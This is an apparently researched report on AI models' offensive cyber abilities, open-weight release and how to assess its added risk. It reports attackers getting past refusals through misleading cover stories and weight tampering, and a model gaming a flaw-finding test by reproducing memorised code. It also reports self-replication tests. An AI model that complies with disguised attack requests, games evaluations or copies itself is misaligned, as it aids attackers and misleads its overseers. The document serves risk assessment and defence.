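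Researchers have begun running tests with active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs AI attackers against simulated networks, first with no defence and then with AI defenders. Each session lasts at most an hour, which is long enough to see whether defenders slow an attacker down but far too short to estimate the chance that they remove it on a given day.

Testers may be able to measure recovery and survival without running an agent for six months. To measure recovery, they could let the agent into a simulated network, remove it, close the route it had used, and record whether it gets back in and what resources that takes. Repeating this twenty times in a week would give a usable estimate. To measure survival, they could let an agent make several copies of itself, delete most of them, and check a day later how many are running.

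## What changes when anyone can download the model?

When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no provider can end a long-running attack by banning the attacker's account. In August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it decided to delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights are released, Z.ai can no longer control who uses that version of the model.

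### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor use, ban accounts, improve its safeguards when somebody gets round them, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. People can copy the files, share them and run them where nobody is watching.

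GTG-1002's espionage campaign shows why those options matter. The operators got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts. If the group had been running a downloaded model, its developer could not have detected the activity or cut off access.

A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in tests Anthropic published in September, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but went along with 64 per cent of them when they came with a misleading cover story. Z.ai can train a better version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

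Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and ban customers much as the developer of a closed model can. This helps against careless attackers, but more careful ones can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

### Why refusal training is a weak substitute

Refusal training is the main safeguard that stays with the model after release. But the tendency to refuse is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

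A model's refusals can fail even if nobody tampers with the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. The testers then gave it 10 tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, and it never refused.

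These results are compatible because security testers build exploits too, and a model can't check who is asking. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is therefore weak evidence of protection, since an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose. A closed provider can at least look at an account's other activity.

### AISI's comparison

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well. It used 70 short tasks from its suite of 96 so it could include older models. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners, and 8 experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per run on *The Last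 Ones*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Ranges | None named; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

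AISI's main estimate is that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests from January to September 2025. But DeepSeek's range result implies a lag of more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best closed models when it came out, and DeepSeek's model couldn't match it seven months later.

AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on *The Last Ones* until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, and the test couldn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The short-task result looks fairly reliable, since the same closed models were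 still the closest matches when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

All the closed models in the table came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 sharply raised the frontier in April. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

### Is the gap closing?

Like AISI, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. For general capabilities, the closest match was GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2.

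CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, compared with AISI's five months on short tasks. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI's is an average across cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, not a measure of cyber lag alone. CAISI based the cyber part on a single benchmark, whose score it estimated from a subset of the tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the lag appeared to be only two months, which is a good reason to prefer outside testers.

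CAISI also reported that the American lead over China tends to be about eight months, which suggests a fairly steady gap in general ability. AISI found a narrowing gap in cyber, and both findings could be true.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models, without giving a lag in months. The answer would depend on what one counts:

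- Kimi K3 completed *The Last Ones* in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.
- It reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier. The best American models averaged 28.5.
- In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained the ability to run any code it liked on the target. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

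GLM-5.3 followed in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give six to seven months, but they count back from October. They place GLM-5.3's scores between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, so counting from GLM-5.3's own release would give a lag of four to five months. The lag grows by a month for every month without a better open model, so estimates need to include the date from which they were measured.

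Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 has repeated much of the April jump in the ability to produce working attacks. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 longer attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon all 12 in similar but not identical tests. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke the rules by reproducing code from memory. This contributed to about 80 per cent of its successful runs in a test of finding planted flaws in open-source software, so its score on that test probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar code.

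In two tests from November, open models came even closer to closed ones. In simulated company networks built by the evaluation firm Vals, a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where they met 27 and 21 of 31 goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the firm A Security in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any closed model tested. But A Security tested no Anthropic models, and the result depended partly on its own system of four agents.

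Open models seem to have caught up somewhat between 2025 and mid-2026. There is little evidence that the gap has narrowed since then, because CAISI estimated it at four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The remaining gap is mostly in long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes it more to unreliability over many steps than to missing security knowledge.

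### What the months measure

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

Some defenders have used that time well. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, those firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, and about 40 per cent more when compared with 26 large firms from other countries. Anthropic had picked the 13, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

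A hospital depends on its software suppliers to fix flaws, because it probably has neither the best model nor anyone to run it. Suppose a closed model gains a new ability in January and an open model matches it in May. If a supplier fixes a flaw in April but the hospital doesn't update its systems until June, the hospital is exposed for a month, even though the supplier finished before the open model caught up.

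Criminals also misuse closed models, so the hospital is at risk before May too. The lag is only the period when those criminals have to go through a provider that can catch them.

### Why the months don't give the size of the gap

On AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 performed like a model from November 2025, nearly seven months earlier. If closed models had stopped improving in November, the same performance would have made it level with the best, even though the model it matched was seven months old. But closed models did improve. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost completed *The Last Ones* in the same comparison.

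If time horizons grow at a steady rate, the size of the gap depends on both the lag and the speed of progress:

Closed model's time horizon ÷ open model's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

These are the ratios for AISI's older and newer estimates of the doubling time:

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
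| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |

A seven-month lag at the faster rate of progress leaves a bigger gap in ability than a ten-month lag at the slower one. The time lag between open and closed models could therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows. The security firm Lyptus Research found that the doubling time and the lag were both 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That would mean closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open models can.

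Progress is less steady than the formula assumes, as the April jump showed, so it is better to report scores as well as months. CAISI reports both. In its May comparison across five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

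An open model's benchmark scores and the number of months it lags behind the best models don't establish whether it is good enough for a particular attack. Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for various offensive tasks, even though better models exist. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at *The Last Ones* supports this. Ten attempts are too few to establish its success rate, but if the rate is one in ten, an attacker who used it against ten small, weakly defended companies, and already had a way into each, would have about a 65 per cent chance of taking over at least one.

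### What it costs to run one

AISI found that the open models were much cheaper than the closed models they resembled. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheaper runs can still fail, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

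Some of this saving comes from comparing cheap models with expensive ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-cost closed model of similar general ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, while GLM-5.3, another open model, cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. DeepSeek's low prices may therefore not be typical of open models.

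These prices are also mostly for using a model on somebody else's computers, where the host can keep logs. Running one privately can cost far more. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $2,100 to $3,400 a day at the rental prices used earlier for a long-running agent. Storing the parameters more compactly would reduce this cost, and smaller models need far fewer chips. But for the largest open models, an attacker may have to choose between the cheapest option and the most private one.

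### What users gain

The features that help an attacker also have legitimate uses. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and use it to search security logs without sending patient data to an outside company. It can also adapt the model to its systems, and no provider can later change or withdraw the model. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

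Defenders are already using open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to help win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies.

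Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument fits defenders such as Hugging Face and Tenzai, whose specialists can put a new model to work immediately. Papadatos's fits a hospital with a small IT team, which gets much less from the same download even though its attackers get just as much.

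### What investigators can no longer see

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, rates providers' logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI. Anthropic's study of banned accounts drew on such logs. When someone runs a model privately, no provider has logs of its use.

The essay predicts that attackers will leave closed providers if open models become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model. This makes providers' reports hard to interpret, because their data would look the same whether attackers had given up or moved to a downloaded model. If a provider bans 800 malicious accounts one year and 400 the next (invented figures), its safeguards may have deterred people from crime, or half of them may have switched models and carried on.

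Other sources can fill only part of the gap. Criminals discuss AI tools on underground forums, but they also exaggerate and sell each other rubbish, and the most skilled attackers rarely post there. Investigators can examine the malware and system logs an attack leaves behind, where inhuman speed may suggest an AI agent, but proving that one was involved is harder. Victims also report only about 15 per cent of cybercrime to law enforcement, according to a US Justice Department figure that the essay cites. Investigators occasionally get into the attacker's own servers, as the security firm Gambit Security did in one case, recovering the instructions the attacker had given Claude Code.

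Open release makes it easier for researchers to test what a model can do, though they can no longer see how people use it. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, whereas measuring the full abilities of closed models required versions with some safeguards switched off.

To recover some of that view, the essay recommends honeypots, which are decoy systems that record how intruders behave. It also proposes a public body to combine evidence from AI providers, cloud companies and others. A honeypot works whichever model the attacker uses, but it records only the attacks that reach it. It would also miss the agents' written reasoning, which METR relied on to reconstruct the July break-in at Hugging Face. When an attacker runs the model privately, that reasoning stays on the attacker's own machines and can be deleted.

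## How can the added risk of releasing weights be judged in advance?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. The usual approach is to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools and models already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for doing this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad agreement that open models should be assessed by their marginal risk.

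Kapoor and colleagues thought people disagreed because they had answered different parts of the question. They checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The study of cyber attacks was a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues, who discussed malware in very broad terms and named no particular attackers. They didn't say how common such attacks already were or compare open models with web searches or closed models. An incomplete study can still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't establish by itself that open models add risk.

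### Six steps for an imaginary release

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at breaking into small office networks, and wants to know how the release would affect medical clinics.

| Step | What the company has to establish | The imaginary release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A small gang takes over clinics' networks and demands ransoms |
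| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Gangs already do it with stolen passwords and free attack tools |
| 3. Existing defences | How well people can already prevent the harm | Most clinics have backups, but few have anyone watching for intruders |
| 4. Added risk | What the model changes, given steps 2 and 3 | Trials of the attack with and without the model |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders could adapt | Suppliers can use the model to find flaws, but clinics are slow to install updates |
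| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | The gang gets no better harness than it has today |

For step 4, a team with the gang's skills attacks 100 simulated clinics with each set of tools. It succeeds 26 times with the new model. These are the results for the alternatives (all figures invented):

| What the gang would use otherwise | Successes in 100 | What the new model adds |
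|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary attack tools | 5 | 21 |
| The best older open model | 20 | 6 |
| A current closed model whose provider stops nobody | 40 | −14 |
| The same closed model, if the provider stops 60 per cent of the successful attacks | 16 | 10 |

The same release adds a lot of risk, adds a little or reduces it, depending on the baseline. The closed model is the hardest baseline to use because the result depends on how well its provider catches criminals. In this example, the new model adds risk only if the provider stops more than 35 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work.

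A sensible gang would use whatever works best. If the provider stops 60 per cent of attacks, the best existing option is the older open model, so the release adds six successes in 100. Keeping the new model on the company's own servers could prevent at most those six, however good the company's monitoring, because the gang could always go back to the older model. The comparison with search engines instead measures how much AI has helped the gang altogether.

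Success rates also don't account for the number of attacks. If the new model is so cheap that the gang attacks 200 clinics instead of 100, the gang succeeds 52 times instead of 20, and most of the added harm comes from the lower price.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through a cyber example, the automated discovery of software flaws, and judged the added risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals using open models for it successfully. Their conclusion was reasonable in February 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Open models have since started building working exploits, so the assessment needs redoing. Writing down the assumptions in step 6 makes it much easier to notice when an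 assessment needs redoing.

### Small additions can add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small additions can amount to a large one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that successive releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any single large step. In the clinic example, five releases that each add six successes would take the gang from 20 in 100 to 50, even though every developer could truthfully report that its own model had added little.

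Setting a limit on the total as well would work in principle but would be hard to enforce. If the limit were 35 successes in 100, the first two releases would go ahead, taking the total to 32, and the third would not. The third developer would have to hold back a model that adds no more to the total than its competitors' models did, and nobody has the authority to make developers in every country comply.

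Supporters of the marginal risk approach can also point out that the baseline changes. If clinics improve their security between releases, the gang's success rate will rise by less than the sum of the increases measured for each release, and it might even fall. To find out, a developer would need to repeat the trial against current defences rather than add up old results.

### What could an attacker make of the model?

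The clinic trial tests the model as the company releases it, but attackers can modify a downloaded model. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the most an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. They then modified the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best training techniques, and kept the modified versions private.

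The testers ran these versions on capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles that require recovering hidden text) and on five fairly simple simulated networks. On professional-level puzzles, the modified model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the testers gave it hints.

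Removing the model's refusals couldn't improve its cyber test results much because the original had never refused in those tests. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model didn't reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

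This is good evidence that gpt-oss was a weak attacker by the standards of August 2025, since people with OpenAI's own training tools couldn't turn it into a strong one. It is much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models in biology but only with o3 in cyber. The cyber results don't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models criminals could already download. The simulated networks couldn't have shown this anyway, because a test can't rank models that all fail it.

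Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the model, because their harness was basic and their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that when searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

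### What $36 buys

Attackers with far less money can also improve a model. In the Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker eight hours of computing time on an H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no outside expert or stronger model to learn from. It could use the time for longer runs, repeated attempts, or improving the agent before using it.

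The study tested an older open-weight Qwen model on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58 per cent on a single attempt. Spending the $36 raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to at least 81 per cent.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. The baseline allowed one attempt, whereas the best results counted a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 58 per cent chance of success, two attempts would raise the chance to 82 per cent. Repetition helps less than that in practice, because puzzles vary in difficulty and the model fails some every time. A real attacker also benefits from repeated attempts, as long as the target allows them.

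Wei and colleagues therefore want separate assessments for targets that attackers can retry freely and targets that limit attempts. A single score for "cyber capability" would not show this difference. Someone who has a copy of a program can study it on their own machine and retry as often as they like. But a hospital's login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand and then succeed within a few attempts.

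In one case $36 bought a large improvement, while in another an attacker with at least $1 million achieved almost nothing, partly because the starting points differed. OpenAI's cyber scores already allowed 12 attempts per puzzle, so its baseline included much of the low-cost gain. OpenAI's model had also been trained extensively as an agent, and its puzzles were harder. A budget is therefore informative only when the starting point is also known, including how many attempts the baseline allows.

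Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the length of each run until the results level off, and publishing evidence that they have levelled off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) goes further by plotting success against a cap on spending per task. Attackers' success on a set of security puzzles rose steadily with spending, while the best models came close to their maximum in a defensive investigation after about 20 tool calls. The two kinds of task are too different for this comparison to prove that money helps attackers more than defenders. But the steady rise is consistent with AISI's finding that tests with small budgets miss some of what a model can do.

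Testers also need to allow for falling costs, because downloaded weights remain available for years. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling two- or threefold a year, as IAPS expects, an attacker with $10,000 could do two years from now what costs $40,000 to $90,000 today.

### Choosing the attacker before the test

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars to spend, and Princeton assumed one with $36. Both choices make sense, but a developer could also choose an attacker that makes its model look harmless. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker in a standard way before they run any tests. Medical researchers similarly register the plan of a trial in advance, which makes it harder to change the question to suit the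 results.

Zhang found that developers' safety policies are vague about cyber attackers. Of 12 developers that had published policies by April 2026, five described no cyber attacker. Others referred to "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" attackers without defining the terms. Magic, an American AI company, was the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Chinese developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, had mostly published nothing of this kind.

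Zhang's profile has six attributes, each with four or five levels. One of the worked examples is a gang of five people who want money quickly:

| Attribute | Level in Zhang's example |
|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models |
| Knowledge of the field | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | A few people with an informal leader |
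| Infrastructure | Dedicated: purpose-built systems that the gang controls |
| Money | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One day to one week |

The attacker's profile then determines the test. For this gang, Zhang suggests measuring whether the model speeds up research on a target and makes up for the members' limited knowledge, over several sessions within a short period. A lone expert with months to work would need a different test, even if a policy classed both as "moderately capable".

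Shared profiles would also make marginal risk easier to compare. Two developers might both report that a model adds ten percentage points to attackers' success, but if one studied beginners and the other professionals, those ten points mean different things. On Zhang's scale, the Princeton attacker's spending falls in the lowest spending band, below $1,000, and the OpenAI attacker's falls in the second highest, $1 million to $10 million.

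The levels are hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the example gang as having "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure, but in the profile rates it "advanced", one level higher, and says it has its own systems. If the scale's designer can make this mistake, two companies could easily rate the same gang differently. There are also 12,500 possible combinations of levels, so a developer would still have to choose a few attackers to study, and it could choose convenient ones.

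Zhang's profile considers the attacker again, but mainly the attacker's capability. It doesn't cover intent and can't describe unintended harm. Like the older model, it also has difficulty accounting for skill borrowed from others. An amateur who can't modify an AI model can download a version that an expert has already modified, so the test should give the amateur that version too.

### When a developer should test again

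The point about borrowed skill is central to a proposal from November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). They divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. A release reaches all four groups at once, and the stronger groups can pass on what they make to the weaker ones. They therefore want developers to assess the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced attacker could produce, and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They don't say how much lower.

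Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework. To judge whether a release is acceptable, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the worst version could do, and how much harm society could absorb. The developer weighs these four factors together, without a formula, and places the release in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or gradual release) or a red zone (no release for now).

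A developer shouldn't rely on an old assessment after a significant change. Tse and colleagues list five triggers for new tests:

- training data
- training methods used after the main training run
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or work as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

These triggers would apply to a developer that tested a chatbot, improved it as an agent and then released the weights relying on the old results. But they mostly concern the developer's own decisions. The list doesn't clearly cover outside changes, such as a stranger publishing a much better harness a month after the release, or a fall in prices that makes long attacks affordable. Tse and colleagues do also recommend periodic reviews of whether the threshold should change in light of the overall trend.

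The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This saves effort, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk. If closed models improve quickly, an open model can drop from "level" to "well below" in a few months while remaining just as useful for attacking a clinic. The red zone partly protects against this because its limits are based on unacceptable outcomes rather than on what competitors have released.

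Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's servers, and the weights came last. This gave the company chances to stop before the release became irreversible. That is a real advantage, but Z.ai deserves some outside scrutiny because it helped write the rules and is using itself as the example.

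The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The replication tests by Air and colleagues cast doubt on this, because Claude couldn't copy itself and had to install an open-weight model instead. The targets were easy, so the tests are far from proof of a serious danger, but they are a reason to include loss of control in the framework.

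### What remains unknown on release day

A model's failure to complete a test attack doesn't prove that it is safe. If a model fails all ten attempts to take over a simulated clinic, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent. More attempts would narrow the range, but only for the same network, harness and budget. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

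Nobody can test versions of a model that other people haven't made yet, and keeping up with them after release takes a lot of resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports a shortage of infrastructure for evaluating thousands of models, especially when testers must also modify each one to find its worst behaviour. If later tests put a released model in the red zone, the developer can do little more than warn defenders and hold back its next model.

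Even a perfect estimate of added risk wouldn't settle whether to release the model. Kapoor and colleagues say their six steps provide no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and cover only kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. The people who benefit may also not be the people who bear the risk. The same release might give a security company a better tool and expose a clinic with no security staff to attacks.

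A developer that is unsure can wait, since it can still release the weights later. But waiting also keeps the model from defenders. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for two more months, Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI's agents in July.

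## How do frameworks connect a model's abilities to real attacks?

A model that can take over a simulated clinic may still be of little use to a real gang. The gang might already have a cheaper way to do the same job, or the model might help with a part of the attack that was never difficult. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers often present a high test score as evidence of risk without checking for either possibility.

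In their paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the technology company Cisco follow the three usual steps of a risk assessment, which are to name a specific misuse, estimate how often attackers will choose it, and estimate how much harm it will do. A capability test covers the first step and part of the second.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer research on adversarial examples as a warning. These are images with small changes that make an AI system mislabel them. More than 7,700 papers citing the original 2013 study deal with such attacks on image classification, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematical technique to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

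### Adoption and impact

In their framework, four factors affect whether attackers adopt an AI ability, and three affect how much harm follows if they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied them to two uses of AI:

| Factor | Affects | Phishing emails written by AI | Technical help from a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Adoption | Yes, nobody has to write the emails | Not by much |
| Larger scale | Adoption | Attackers can still reach many people | No dramatic change |
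| Accessibility | Adoption | Easy for beginners | Speeds up learning, but a novice still can't run a whole attack |
| Evasion of defences | Adoption | Perhaps, because the writing is more fluent | No change expected |
| Who the attackers are | Impact | Anyone from petty criminals to states | A broad range, including state groups |
| Novelty | Impact | None, people already write such emails | Speeds up known methods |
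| More attackers | Impact | Few, because emails are a small part of the work | Few, because users need technical knowledge |

The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, although the first four rows suggest that scammers should have rushed to adopt AI-written emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, after which the numbers stayed fairly stable. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web addresses. If losing free web addresses could cut phishing so sharply, writing the emails probably wasn't what limited it.

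Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes flawless emails would be worse at singling out those people.

These counts are good evidence about what limited phishing but poor evidence about how many scammers adopted AI. Even if every scammer had switched from writing emails to generating them with AI, the number of attacks could have stayed the same while each one became cheaper to produce or more convincing.

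### The chat assistant test, and what came after it

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might send to a chat assistant. Each was for help with one small technical task, such as fixing a script, and did not reveal the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90 to 99 per cent of the requests. Claude's answers were correct 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4's 52 per cent and Gemini's 33 per cent.

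The same models answered only 8 to 34 per cent of the cyber crime requests in HarmBench, an older test made up of openly malicious requests, such as how to break into someone's accounts. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 a year and a half later showed the same gap between openly malicious and technical requests.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated this misuse as a moderate risk, even though the model nearly always helps and is right about half the time, because of the weak entries in the last column of the table. The rating is a judgement, since they set no scale for the factors and no rule for combining them. Anthropic later put numbers on similar factors in ARiES.

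The test's 100 requests also left out some important tasks: getting into a network, moving between machines, and "resource development", the ATT&CK tactic that includes writing malware. Malware and movement between machines both turned out to matter in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts.

Later evidence supports the method more than its original conclusion. In Anthropic's data, phishing became less common during the year, which fits the idea that writing emails wasn't AI's main appeal to attackers. But most of the banned accounts used a coding agent, not just a chat assistant. An agent can lower costs, attack many targets at once and make up for missing skill, so applying the same seven factors now gives a much higher risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had expected something like this, and named the automation of ransomware work after a break-in as a development that would raise the risk.

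They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Testers who had studied only what criminals were doing in January 2025 would have focused on chat assistants and had no earlier results for comparison when agents arrived. Broad, low-effort tests, plus a few detailed ones for the misuses that attackers have adopted, would provide early warning while making good use of researchers' limited time.

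### Where an attack costs the most

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a framework around the idea that AI matters most where an attack is expensive. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time, money or expertise. Their method has four steps:

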